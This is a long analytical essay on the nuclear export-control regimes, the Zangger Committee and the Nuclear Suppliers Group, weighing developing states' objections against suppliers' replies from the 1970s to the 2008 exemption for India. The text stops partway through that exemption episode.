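After India's test, the suppliers needed export rules that, unlike the Zangger list, were not tied to the NPT. India had used Canadian and American technology, including a Canadian research reactor. The reactor came without safeguards, partly because Canada and India agreed the sale before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history of the NSG based largely on British government archives, adds that France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty. The American official Charles Van Doren told the British that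 France could not accept the Zangger rules because they were tied to the NPT.

France also influenced which states the new rules covered. It had not joined the NPT and thought that linking export policy to the treaty was discriminatory. In November 1975 it sought confirmation that the guidelines would apply to sales to members as well as non-members. The Zangger conditions had applied almost entirely to non-members, but under the London guidelines a developing state that had joined the treaty faced the same written terms as one that had refused to. According to the United Nations Secretariat, developing parties later complained that suppliers did too little to distinguish members from non-members. France's objection to such a distinction was part of the cause.

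The guidelines added three main requirements. One was that the buyer protect nuclear material against theft, to levels based on IAEA recommendations. This condition has no basis in the text of the NPT, which deals with what governments do with nuclear material and does not mention theft. However, few governments would defend leaving plutonium unguarded, and the burden on an honest buyer is modest. More significantly, the suppliers took a recommendation that states were free to ignore and made it a term of sale, as they later did with the additional protocol.

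The know-how clause dealt with copying. Suppose a state outside the treaty buys an enrichment plant under inspection, studies it and builds a second one from local parts. No supplier has shipped anything for the second plant, so Article III.2 might not cover it. In a later revision reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the clause requires the buyer to accept inspection of any plant of the same type that it builds within an agreed period. Plants are of the same type if they rely on the same or similar physical or chemical processes. The clause extends inspection in states outside the treaty, but it adds almost nothing for a treaty member, whose material is already under inspection wherever it is.

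The third requirement was that suppliers exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, the technology behind them and material usable in weapons. An early version also barred buyers from enriching uranium above 20 per cent in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent. France had by then agreed to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and told Pakistan so in March 1977. Pakistan was outside the treaty, but the guideline also applied to treaty members.

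The treaty's text favours the Non-Aligned states on this requirement. Article III.2 expressly covers equipment for the "production of special fissionable material", which includes enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and allows its sale under safeguards. The drafters evidently expected such sales. Nuclear-weapon states can cite Article I to justify restraint, but other suppliers have to defend it on its merits.

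### Why developing states treated the two groups differently

Developing states resented the London group more than the Zangger Committee, although exporters ran both and neither admitted buyers as such. According to the United Nations Secretariat, they accepted the Zangger list as a workable way to carry out Article III.2, even if they might have preferred another. They thought the London guidelines exaggerated the danger that states would misuse civilian technology and made it harder for them to acquire what their economies needed.

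British records support the finding from the suppliers' side. In 1981 Britain wanted common controls on parts for enrichment centrifuges and took its proposal to the Zangger Committee instead of the NSG. According to Stewart, British officials said the Committee had more members and drew its authority from commitments under the NPT, so the developing countries' bloc at the UN was less likely to attack it as a club of nuclear "haves". But the Committee's limited mandate kept the resulting controls narrow.

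Developing states objected more to the London guidelines than to the Zangger list. Exclusion from the meetings cannot explain the difference, because they had no more part in writing one than the other. The Secretariat attributed the difference to the treaty's text, but self-interest could also explain it. The Zangger conditions applied mostly to states outside the treaty, so developing members would have lost little by accepting them. It is unclear from the evidence which motive mattered, because the rules that went beyond the text were largely the same ones that restricted members.

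The distinction did not hold everywhere, either. According to the Secretariat, by 1985 the remaining complaints were more about the equality of states than about economic damage. In 1994 the Non-Aligned foreign ministers met in Cairo and objected to "ad-hoc export-control groups" in general, without exempting the Zangger Committee. By then the dual-use list, which many developing countries considered poorly defined, had again widened the gap between suppliers and buyers.

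### Full-scope safeguards

Several suppliers had wanted from the start to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. In September 1975 Britain believed that four of the seven London governments supported this condition and that two more would follow if France agreed, but France refused. The full group stopped meeting after September 1977. By then the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing, and France opposed further sessions, partly because it expected developing countries to think the suppliers were ganging up on them.

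The group next met in The Hague in March 1991. Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme as the main reason, but a change in French policy made agreement possible. France had indicated that it could now accept full-scope safeguards, and it would join the NPT in August 1992. In Warsaw in April 1992, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Members could still honour existing contracts, and they allowed some exceptions for safety.

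The rule requiring comprehensive safeguards matters only to buyers outside the treaty, and the Non-Aligned group supports it. *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT for a preparatory meeting, calls such safeguards "a condition for any cooperation in the nuclear area" with states outside the treaty. Buyers and suppliers agree on this rule but disagree about the exception that the NSG later made for India.

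### Dual-use goods and the supplier's judgement

Pakistan's enrichment programme had shown the need for dual-use controls in the 1970s. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, devices that regulate the electricity supply to motors. Ordinary inverters run lifts and other machinery, but some high-frequency models suit enrichment centrifuges. No trigger list covered inverters. The NSG was no longer meeting, so Britain imposed its own control in 1978, by which time Pakistan had working centrifuges. Britain also approached other governments one by one, starting with five whose companies it believed made the devices.

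Some of the reluctance came from inside the British government, where an official at the Department of Trade wrote in October 1978 that he was worried about the effect on non-nuclear trade. He accepted the control on the assumption that Britain would refuse a licence only if the inverters could be used with centrifuges and probably would be. Developing states later raised much the same concern, that a control aimed at a few bomb programmes would hamper ordinary industry.

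Iraq's purchases created the political support for new controls. The country belonged to the NPT and had full-scope safeguards, yet it bought dual-use goods that no NSG list covered and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. A working group drafted the controls in nine months, and the NSG adopted them at Warsaw in 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, later denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but he credited the Gulf War with much of the support needed for an early agreement.

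Two years later, in Madrid, the NSG adopted the rule that a supplier must be satisfied that a sale will not aid proliferation, even when the buyer belongs to the treaty. The group's account of the rule names no country, though Iraq was the obvious recent example. At the same meeting, the group closed a route by which a non-member could buy from an NSG state and resell without full-scope safeguards. In 2005 it added the condition that a buyer of nuclear goods have effective export controls of its own. The treaty partly supports this condition, because Article III.2 binds every party that exports, including a developing country that resells what it has bought.

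### Testing the suppliers' replies

Suppliers point to Iraq to show that a state can join the treaty, accept full-scope safeguards and still pursue a bomb. This objection to the Non-Aligned position is hard to rebut. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, in *Safeguards* and a companion paper, *Verification* (2025), calls on parties to refrain from "any restriction or limitation" on nuclear transfers to treaty members with comprehensive safeguards. Under that rule, suppliers could not have refused Iraq in the 1980s, even if they suspected it was seeking a bomb.

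However, Iraq's case justifies less than suppliers sometimes claim. It supports monitoring dual-use goods and keeping some power to refuse a member of the treaty. It cannot support the demand for full-scope safeguards, because Iraq had already accepted them. Nor does it show that suppliers should be free to refuse without publishing criteria or giving reasons, as the 1994 rule allows. Under that rule, a compliant buyer that meets every written condition cannot find out what else would satisfy the supplier.

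The NSG also replies that licensing is every state's sovereign prerogative and that Article III.2, by addressing "each State Party", puts the responsibility on individual governments. This is right for specially designed equipment. The article imposes no duty for dual-use goods, so a government that controls them relies on its ordinary power over its own trade. Governments can limit that power by treaty, and in Article IV they promised to facilitate the fullest possible exchange. A government's sovereign right to decide on a licence does not show that refusing one is consistent with that promise.

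Since 2004, suppliers' export controls have had a firmer legal basis outside the NPT. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges all states to maintain effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons and related materials. These must include export controls, but the resolution does not require states to adopt the NSG's conditions.

Suppliers also reply that the treaty's members asked for the stricter rules. At the 1990 review conference, the committee on safeguards urged suppliers to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of new sales. It also observed that some items not covered by Article III.2, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons, mattered to proliferation, and it called for early consultations to coordinate controls on them. The NSG cites both passages as reasons for its 1992 decisions. But the parties could not agree on disarmament, so the conference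 ended without a final declaration and the full membership never adopted the committee's text.

The suppliers have better evidence than that text for full-scope safeguards. The 1985 conference had already recommended, by consensus, that suppliers take effective steps towards obtaining a commitment to such safeguards from their customers. In 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, they also adopted a set of principles known as Decision 2. Its paragraph 12 says that new arrangements to supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states should require the buyer to accept full-scope safeguards and make a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear explosives. Decision 2 did not amend the treaty, but it gave the parties' political backing to full-scope safeguards, which the NSG had made a condition of supply three years earlier.

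Paragraph 12 gives the other conditions no such support. It covers the same goods as Article III.2 and leaves out dual-use items, the additional protocol and the supplier's own judgement of the buyer. It does not rule these conditions out either, since it calls full-scope safeguards a "necessary precondition" without saying that they are sufficient. Developing states might nevertheless infer from the omissions that suppliers may require only full-scope safeguards.

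For dual-use goods, the suppliers can cite only the committee text of 1990 and some later, more general language. The committee asked for consultations among states, without prejudice to Article IV, but did not ask a group of exporters to draw up a list alone. The 2000 conference called on parties to ensure that their dual-use exports to states outside the treaty did not help a weapons programme. It did not endorse controls on sales to members. The case for the dual-use list therefore depends on what Pakistan and Iraq did, and that evidence is strong enough to justify the list without a mandate.

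### The additional protocol

Suppliers have argued longest over enrichment and reprocessing. In the 1990s the NSG agreed only to exercise restraint, and the American proposal to limit sales to states that already had working plants did not become the rule. In 2011 the group settled on a list of criteria. Under the criteria, as given in a 2012 paper from the Turkish think tank EDAM, suppliers should approve such a transfer only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Until then, a buyer may meet this condition by carrying out safeguards agreements with the IAEA that include a regional system of accounting for nuclear material.

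That alternative fits Argentina and Brazil. Neither has a protocol, but they have a joint agency, ABACC, that accounts for nuclear material in both countries. ABACC and the IAEA inspect together under an agreement with the two governments. The word "pending" suggests that the NSG regarded the arrangement as a step toward a protocol, though the passage sets no deadline.

Some suppliers want to go much further. In *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of Western states that also belong to the NSG, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, asks all states to require a protocol for every new supply arrangement with a non-nuclear-weapon state. A reactor sale would then need one, as the sale of an enrichment plant does now. This would affect the 40 states that have comprehensive safeguards but no protocol. However, Maletta and colleagues count 13 states that have signed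 a protocol without ratifying it, so some buyers may lack one more because of delay than because they object in principle.

The Vienna Group denies that this would be an extra condition. It argues that a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol is now the verification standard under Article III.1. The article requires safeguards on all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. The IAEA needs both instruments to conclude that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use.

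The Non-Aligned group answers that states must not turn a voluntary measure into a legal obligation. It also relies on Article III.3, under which safeguards must not hamper the parties' economic development or their cooperation in peaceful nuclear work.

The Non-Aligned group has the better legal case. Article III.1 obliges a state to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated", and a state that has concluded a comprehensive agreement has done this. The article also refers to "the Agency's safeguards system", which has developed since 1968, and the Vienna Group could argue that the duty develops with it. But the IAEA's board made the protocol voluntary. If the Vienna Group were right, 40 states would be in breach of the treaty, yet in its paper the group only urges them to conclude protocols "without further delay".

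A supplier that makes an Additional Protocol a condition of sale does not legally oblige the buyer to accept one, because the buyer can keep its existing safeguards and forgo the purchase. The Non-Aligned objection does not fully address this point. The objection is stronger if every supplier imposes the same condition, since a state that wants a reactor and cannot build one would then have little real choice.

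The technical case for making the Additional Protocol a condition of supply is also strongest where the NSG already does so. Iraq deceived inspectors who worked from its declarations, and a hidden enrichment plant is more dangerous than a hidden pump. The protocol would still give inspectors useful information about a country that wants one power reactor running on imported fuel, but the risk it guards against is smaller there.

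Maletta and colleagues report that Brazil regards the protocol as an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons when the nuclear-weapon states have done too little to disarm. Egypt, which also has no protocol, has long resisted new obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. Both objections are about reciprocity, not whether the protocol works. A supplier could agree that the nuclear powers have neglected disarmament and still want to know whether its customer has a hidden plant.

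ABACC is a more practical answer, because Argentina and Brazil each have a strong interest in what the other is doing. It still does not give the IAEA the access that an Additional Protocol would. By accepting ABACC, even provisionally, the NSG showed that it could relax a condition it considered important. Argentina and Brazil belong to the NSG, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a text that excluded it. Egypt had no vote because it is not a member.

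## Rules written without the recipient states

The third premise of the Non-Aligned argument is that suppliers write the rules without the states that receive the technology. This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if every rule were sensible. Egypt could agree with each of the NSG's 2011 criteria for enrichment sales and still object that it had no say in them.

The premise that recipient states have no part in writing the rules is largely correct as a description. Most of the treaty's parties belong to neither supplier group, and only members take part in decisions. The United Nations Secretariat observed in 1995 that most suppliers were also major buyers, which gives them a reason to keep the rules workable. But only buyers inside the group can block a rule that would hurt them.

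A recipient could take part by reading the finished rules, commenting on drafts or voting. Suppliers already publish the finished rules. The Non-Aligned states have always wanted more than that, but they have sometimes left unclear whether they want to comment or to vote.

### The demand from 1994 to 2025

When the Non-Aligned foreign ministers objected to ad hoc export-control groups at Cairo in 1994, they proposed that states instead deal with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory disarmament agreements". They wanted disarmament treaties that bind every state alike, rather than seats in the NSG or a better export list. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is such a treaty, since it bans chemical weapons for all its parties. The NPT treats five states differently from the rest, and no supplier group could change that.

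The Movement made narrower demands in 1998. Its working paper for a preparatory meeting, reprinted in Acronym's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998), called for removing "unilaterally enforced restrictive measures" that go beyond the treaty's safeguards. It did not ask for a part in writing export rules, but it did ask that no party lose its rights because of allegations the IAEA had not verified, which would take an important judgement away from the suppliers.

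In its paper for the 2010 review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties (2010) again complained of undue restrictions. It asked for wide consultation only on the related issue of international nuclear fuel guarantees, saying that any such scheme had to address "the views and concerns of all States Parties".

The 2025 working paper on the inalienable right repeats the four adjectives of 1994 but omits the word "disarmament". In it, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties added that non-proliferation control arrangements should be transparent and open to participation by all states. Suppliers could grant this by admitting any government that applied.

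However, the same paragraph also prescribes that the open arrangements must not restrict developing countries' access to what they need for peaceful purposes, and must require every outside buyer to join the treaty and accept full-scope safeguards. A fair procedure can produce a result that some participants dislike, but these terms rule out one such result in advance. A body that could not restrict sales to developing members of the treaty would have little left to decide about them, and suppliers would have little reason to join.

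In its 2025 paper on safeguards, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT rejects "unilaterally imposed prescriptions" and calls the IAEA's multilateral mechanisms the most appropriate way to deal with verification. On that view, the IAEA's members should decide whether a buyer needs an additional protocol, rather than a few dozen exporters setting the requirement in their terms of sale.

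Suppliers can answer that a government needs nobody's permission to write its own export law. That answer works well for the NSG, whose guidelines coordinate national policies, but less well for the Zangger Committee (2026), which describes its work as contributing to the interpretation of Article III.2 and offering guidance to all parties. A treaty's meaning concerns all its parties, and 39 of them cannot settle it for the other 152. The Committee does not claim that they can, since it treats its understandings as unilateral declarations by its members.

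Legally, then, the procedural objection applies more directly to the Zangger Committee than to the NSG, although developing states have objected less to the Committee. In practice, the two are also hard to separate. In 2007 the Committee agreed on procedures to make it easier to harmonise its lists with the NSG's trigger list, so a change that begins in the NSG can become part of the Committee's reading of the treaty.

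### The Committee on Assurances of Supply and the 1987 conference

Governments twice tried to negotiate the terms of nuclear trade in a forum that included the recipient states. The first attempt followed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large technical study that ended in 1980. According to an IAEA account of the study's final session, participants believed they had found ways to strengthen assurances of supply while keeping the risk of proliferation low. In June 1980 the IAEA's board set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to continue the work.

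The developing states wanted protection against suppliers that changed the terms after a sale. A country that has built a power reactor depends on fuel deliveries for decades, so a supplier that threatens to stop them has strong leverage over it. Acronym's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) reports that export controls first became a major dispute at the review conference of August and September 1980. Non-Aligned states argued there that suppliers should honour all contracts with treaty members and add no conditions unilaterally. They also called it unacceptable to threaten a cut-off to negotiate stricter terms.

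Some industrial states were sympathetic. According to the IAEA record, France told that year's General Conference that it wanted an organised market that guaranteed users a supply at a reasonable price. At the General Assembly, Austria welcomed the new committee. According to the United Nations record, its delegate also saw a large measure of agreement on Articles III and IV at the review conference, although the conference had adopted no final document.

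The committee's terms of reference covered both more predictable long-term supply and effective assurances of non-proliferation. Its members could not agree on common principles for nuclear cooperation and suspended its work in 1987. Participants at the 1990 review conference discussed reviving it, but the suppliers revived the NSG instead the following March. In 1995 the United Nations Secretariat wrote that the committee still existed but was "no longer active".

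The second half of that mandate was probably the difficult part. In 1980 the treaty's own members could not agree whether full-scope safeguards should be a condition of supply, and the Secretariat names this as one of two reasons that year's review conference failed. The IAEA also included India and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty and had plants closed to inspectors. They would have found it very hard to accept any assurance strict enough for suppliers such as Canada and the United States.

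The suppliers also had little to lose from a stalemate, because their London guidelines of 1978 stayed in force while the committee talked and would remain so if it failed. Recipients needed an agreement to change anything. Since the suppliers could get most of what they wanted by waiting, the committee's failure is weaker evidence against wide participation than it first appears.

The second attempt was a UN conference on cooperation in peaceful nuclear energy, held in Geneva in 1987, several years after Non-Aligned states had called for it in the General Assembly. It was meant to produce principles of cooperation that all states could accept, but the delegates did not agree on any.

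The conference came at a bad time. A reactor at Chernobyl had exploded the year before, and rising costs had already led many countries to pause building nuclear plants. With fewer reactors to sell or buy, neither side had a strong reason to compromise. But the conference also had the same problem as the committee, because it needed agreement from states that disagreed about what a buyer should have to promise.

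### What the review conferences adopted

After these two failures, the review conferences were the main place where recipients could influence the suppliers. Delegates draft the conference texts in committees and put brackets round disputed words, but a text represents the parties' agreed position only if the full conference adopts it by consensus. If a committee cannot agree, its chair may issue a version on his or her own responsibility. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) opens with a warning that it is "not agreed language".

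The Zangger Committee collects most of the relevant passages in its 2026 paper. The table separates the passages the parties adopted from those they did not.

| Year | Passage on the supplier groups | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Notes that suppliers have adopted minimum safeguards requirements; names no group | Adopted |
| 1985 | Asks that improvements to the trigger list take account of new technology; names no group | Adopted |
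| 1990 | Names the Zangger Committee, urges all states to adopt its requirements, and asks it not to hamper parties' peaceful programmes | Committee text |
| 1995 | Calls for transparency in export controls through dialogue among parties | Adopted, as paragraph 17 of Decision 2 |
| 1995 | Names the Zangger Committee and calls for wider consultation on writing and reviewing its guidelines | Working-group text |
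| 2000 | Asks that any supplier arrangement be transparent and not hamper peaceful uses | Adopted, as paragraph 53 |
| 2010 | Encourages states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" | Adopted, as Action 36 |
| 2015 | Repeats the 2010 wording | Chair's text |
| 2022 | Notes the NSG's dual-use list without naming the group; asks that supplier arrangements "continue to be transparent" | Chair's text |

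The 1990 passage was a compromise. Suppliers got the Zangger Committee's name into a conference text for the first time, along with a call for every state to apply the Committee's rules to sales outside the treaty. In return, the passage recognised that listed items were essential for peaceful nuclear programmes and asked the Committee to ensure that its requirements did not stop parties from acquiring them. The conference then collapsed over a ban on nuclear testing. Some parties feared losing the agreed passages, so they had the IAEA circulate them as an official document.

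Committee texts also vary in how much support they had. In 1990 the committee urged suppliers to "require" full-scope safeguards, and the NSG later cited this passage as a reason for doing so. But Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, reports that Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Soviet Union and Switzerland had reservations about that word and preferred "jointly require". All five were suppliers, so the passage did not yet have the full support of the states it addressed.

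The 1995 working group came closest to what the recipients had asked for. It called for "wider participation in international consultations among all interested States parties" on how the guidelines were written and reviewed, which would have given recipients a hearing before the suppliers decided. The working group reached informal consensus on the text, and the IAEA published it for information, but the full conference never adopted it. In its 2026 paper, the Zangger Committee summarises the passage as a call for "international consultations among all interested States" without mentioning the writing of guidelines, though it prints the full wording in an annex.

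Paragraph 17 of Decision 2, which the parties adopted, says that states should promote transparency "within the framework of dialogue and cooperation among all interested States party" to the treaty. Dialogue goes further than publication because it implies that somebody answers. But the paragraph does not say when the dialogue should happen, so a supplier can satisfy its wording by explaining a rule after adopting it.

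In 2000 another working group on export controls negotiated a package. According to the Zangger Committee's own history, the package combined a reference to the Committee with ideas for better dialogue, including some coordination within the IAEA. The reference then became tied to unrelated disputes, and the conference ended before delegates resolved them. Paragraph 53 survived and was wider than the 1990 request, because it addressed "any supplier arrangement" and so included the NSG, but it gave recipients no part in the drafting.

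In both 1995 and 2000, delegates discussed the same exchange, in which the suppliers would be recognized by name and the recipients would be consulted. Each time, the full conference adopted neither part. The suppliers could manage without recognition because their rules applied anyway, but the recipients had no other way to obtain consultation.

Action 36 of 2010 pleased both sides because they could read it differently. Its phrase "multilaterally negotiated" echoes the Non-Aligned demand of 1994. It also uses the word "understandings", which is the Zangger Committee's own name for its rules, and the Committee lists Action 36 among the conference's references to its work. The 2010 text left out the word "universal", which would not describe guidelines negotiated by 48 governments, though they are multilateral in the ordinary sense.

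The chair's 2022 text would have moved the wording towards the suppliers' position. It welcomed states' "increasing adherence" to multilaterally negotiated guidelines, which almost certainly means the suppliers' rules. For the recipients, it included a call to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". The 2022 conference adopted neither passage. Export controls came up again in Main Committee II in 2026, as the transcript of its first meeting shows (United Nations, 2026), but that conference also ended without an agreed document. Action 36 is therefore still the latest adopted wording on the guidelines.

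### Whether the parties have consented

If all parties had accepted the supplier groups in these texts, the procedural objection would be much weaker, because the recipients would have agreed to let others write the rules. Stoiber, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, describes two views on whether an adopted text is binding. In 2003 Cuba's delegate held that certain language in the 2000 document bound all parties, but the American delegate said his government did not consider itself bound by every statement in it.

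International law gives some support to the Cuban view. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means. Stoiber reasons that a consensus document can count as such an agreement, at least until a later one replaces it. He also considers unbracketed committee passages useful signs of what was generally acceptable. But these passages, including those of 1990 and 1995 that name the Zangger Committee, cannot count as an agreement between the parties because the conference as a whole did not adopt them.

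Each side's view of the final documents creates a problem for its own position. In 2010 the Non-Aligned group wrote that parties must comply with obligations "agreed by consensus at the Review Conferences". On that view, suppliers must be transparent and must not hamper peaceful uses, as paragraph 53 asks. But the Non-Aligned states also joined the consensus on paragraph 53, which presupposes that supplier arrangements exist and will keep formulating guidelines. This is hard to reconcile with their 1994 objection to the "continued functioning" of such groups. If final documents are only statements of policy, as the United States holds, they show only political support for export controls.

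The adopted passages support much of what suppliers do. The parties have accepted that export controls are legitimate, that the trigger list needs regular review and that new buyers should have full-scope safeguards. Suppliers add that in January 1992 the heads of state and government on the UN Security Council, whose members included India and Zimbabwe, stressed "the importance of effective export controls". These statements make it hard to argue that only exporters want these controls.

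None of the adopted passages in the table settles who should write the rules, names either group, or endorses the NSG's guidelines as a whole, and diplomats choose the word "notes" when they do not want to approve. Stoiber describes the later final documents as the product of bargaining, in which each political grouping tries to get its concerns into the text. A government may therefore accept a sentence on export controls in order to save one on disarmament. The parties have consented to export controls and tolerated the supplier groups, but they have not given the groups authority to make rules for everyone.

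### Publication, membership and deadlock

Suppliers reply that their rules are public. The IAEA has circulated the Zangger list since 1974 and the London guidelines since 1978, so any buyer can read the conditions before it signs a contract. Publication answers the charge that the rules are secret, but not the objection that recipients had no say in them, because it comes after the decision. The Secretariat records that developing countries did not think publication was enough. Some of the groups' work also remains private, since Zangger Committee members share their annual returns on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty only with one another.

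The Zangger Committee has tried to be more open than this. Since 2001 it has offered treaty parties outside the group talks about its list, its conditions of supply and how to join. It describes itself as a technical body and warns that these talks "will not be a political dialogue". Before the 2015 review conference, it issued a working paper on its export procedures and invited every party to the treaty to co-sponsor it. Outsiders could therefore support the paper only after it had been written.

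Suppliers also point out that the groups have grown. The Zangger Committee began with 15 states. It had 35 when it submitted its paper to the 2000 review conference (Zangger Committee, 2000), and it now has 39, having since added Belarus, Croatia, Kazakhstan and New Zealand. Membership is still open only to actual or potential suppliers.

This criterion makes sense for a club of exporters, but it excludes any country that only imports nuclear equipment, however much it buys, so growth in membership will not bring in the recipients. As nuclear industry spreads, a few more states join, and those left outside are increasingly the ones with the least to sell and the least influence.

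The suppliers have a better case when they say that the work is technical. In 2008, for example, the Zangger Committee added text on valves specially designed for centrifuge enrichment plants. Having 191 states draft that entry would gain little, because few governments have engineers who can judge whether it covers the right valves, and most that do are already members. Discussing exactly which parts a centrifuge needs could also help someone who wanted to build one.

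The same defence does not cover the conditions of supply. Whether a buyer must have an additional protocol and how far a supplier may rely on its own suspicion are policy questions, which an importing state can judge as well as an exporter. Stoiber observes that suppliers and recipients disagree sharply over whether the "fullest possible exchange" includes enrichment and reprocessing, and he writes that governments have usually debated the matter in other forums, such as the NSG, for that reason. Most recipients are therefore absent when the NSG discusses the question that most divides them from suppliers. Suppliers have answered this part of the procedural objection least well.

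Their last reply is that a universal body would never decide anything. The European Leadership Network (2023), a think tank, warned that admitting more states to the NSG complicates decisions by consensus, and that tension among existing members had already made the guidelines and lists hard to amend. The Committee on Assurances of Supply, the 1987 conference and the repeated failures of the review conferences also support this argument. If each of 191 states could block a change, the lists would probably fall behind the technology, and a government that wanted a bomb could veto controls on the parts it needed.

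That is a strong argument against giving every state a veto, but recipients could have a larger role without one. The IAEA's board, which includes developing states, approved the model additional protocol in 1997, so a mixed body can agree on demanding rules. Suppliers could also keep the final decision but consult all treaty parties first. They would publish a proposed condition, invite comments, reply to them and then decide by consensus, as they do now. This would fit the unadopted 1995 text and do more to honor paragraph 17 than a seminar held after the decision.

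Consultation would slow the suppliers down, and a buyer with something to hide could place its orders before the new rule took effect. Suppliers would need an exception for urgent cases, as when Britain acted against Pakistan's purchases of inverters in 1978. The 2011 criteria on enrichment were not urgent, since the suppliers had argued over them for years. Egypt could not have used consultation to block them, but the NSG would have had to answer Egypt's objection before making the additional protocol a condition of sale.

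## Supply to states outside the treaty and the charge of double standards

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet since 2008 it has been able to buy reactors and uranium on much the same terms as Egypt, which joined and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. The fourth premise of the Non-Aligned argument, that suppliers relax their conditions for states outside the treaty, is based on cases like this.

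Critics call this a double standard, but unequal treatment is a double standard only if the rule's purpose does not justify it. A supplier that sells a coolant pump to Egypt and refuses the same pump to Pakistan treats the two countries unequally, but the refusal serves the rule's purpose, which is to keep nuclear goods away from uninspected programmes such as Pakistan's.

Developing states make three charges of double standards. The first is that five states may keep nuclear weapons while all others must do without. The treaty itself makes this distinction, and the suppliers follow it. The NSG requires full-scope safeguards only of non-nuclear-weapon states, so a member can sell fuel to China without asking it to open its military plants to inspection. India and Pakistan made this complaint for decades. Their nuclear officials saw the treaty as discrimination by rich states against poor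 ones (Hibbs 2024, *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*). No supplier group could remove the inequality without a change to the treaty.

Another charge is that suppliers favour themselves over recipients. The written conditions show little sign of this, since NSG members must give the same assurances as any other importer. Their advantage comes from writing the rules and, for some, from having mastered enrichment early.

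The fourth premise depends on the remaining charge, that suppliers treat states outside the treaty as well as they treat its parties, or better.

### Preferential treatment for treaty parties

This complaint is older than the India exception. At the 1990 review conference, delegates drafted a passage on Article IV under which non-nuclear-weapon parties with the required safeguards agreement would receive "preferential treatment" in all activities promoting peaceful nuclear energy, with particular regard to developing countries. The draft "recalled" this principle, so the delegates evidently did not think it was new. The conference never adopted the text, but five years later the United Nations Secretariat reported that developing parties still cited it when they objected that suppliers did too little to distinguish them from states outside the treaty.

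The Non-Aligned states' charge of double standards had merit. Until 1992, a state that joined the treaty gave up nuclear weapons but gained no better access to the nuclear market. The NSG's guidelines let members sell a reactor to India or Pakistan, which were outside the treaty, if inspectors had access to that reactor and its fuel. Egypt, a treaty member, had opened its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, while Pakistan needed to open only what it bought, yet both could order the same reactor.

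Preference for treaty parties could mean better terms, such as cheaper finance or priority in delivery, or it could mean excluding outsiders altogether. The 1990 draft points towards better terms. In 1992 the NSG instead excluded outsiders by making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The group's history, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the result as ensuring that only NPT parties and other states with full-scope agreements could benefit from nuclear transfers.

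India could not meet the new condition without disarming. The treaty counts it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so full-scope inspection would cover the material in its bombs. The treaty's parties endorsed the condition in paragraph 12 of Decision 2 in 1995. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, NSG members held a special meeting and reaffirmed their guidelines.

### From the 2005 joint statement to the 2008 decision

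The United States had pressed the group to adopt the 1992 rule and later asked it to make an exception. Hibbs reports that advisers to George W. Bush were preparing to resume civilian nuclear trade with India before he took office in January 2001. They saw a richer and militarily stronger India as a counterweight to China.

In a joint statement on 18 July 2005, Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said that India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under IAEA inspection. The United States would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation. Congress then had to change a law it had passed in response to the 1974 test, India had to negotiate an inspection agreement with the IAEA, and the NSG had to lift its own condition, which would otherwise still bind other suppliers.

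The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) exempted India from its full-scope safeguards requirement on 6 September, in a decision that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/734. Members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for civilian plants under IAEA inspection. All the other guidelines continue to apply, including those on restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members must tell one another at each annual meeting which trigger-list transfers they have approved.

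The decision rests on seven steps that India had taken or promised:

- It would separate civilian from military plants in stages and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA.
- It had negotiated an inspection agreement for those plants, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008.
- It would sign an additional protocol covering them.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it.
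- It would maintain an effective national system of export controls.
- It would bring its control lists into line with the NSG's and follow the group's guidelines.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.

Under the inspection agreement and the additional protocol, India gave inspectors access to plants it had previously kept closed. India gave up less under other items on the list. The moratorium was already ten years old, and the promise to work towards a new treaty did not limit how much plutonium India could make in the meantime.

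The members also cited "the energy needs of India" as a reason for their decision. Developing parties to the treaty have energy needs too, and Article IV requires suppliers to consider them, but no supplier group has waived a condition for a party because of its energy needs.

### How the holdouts came to agree

The NSG decided by consensus, so each of its 45 members at the time had a veto. A first meeting on 21 and 22 August 2008 failed to reach consensus. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the members that thought the American draft attached too few conditions.

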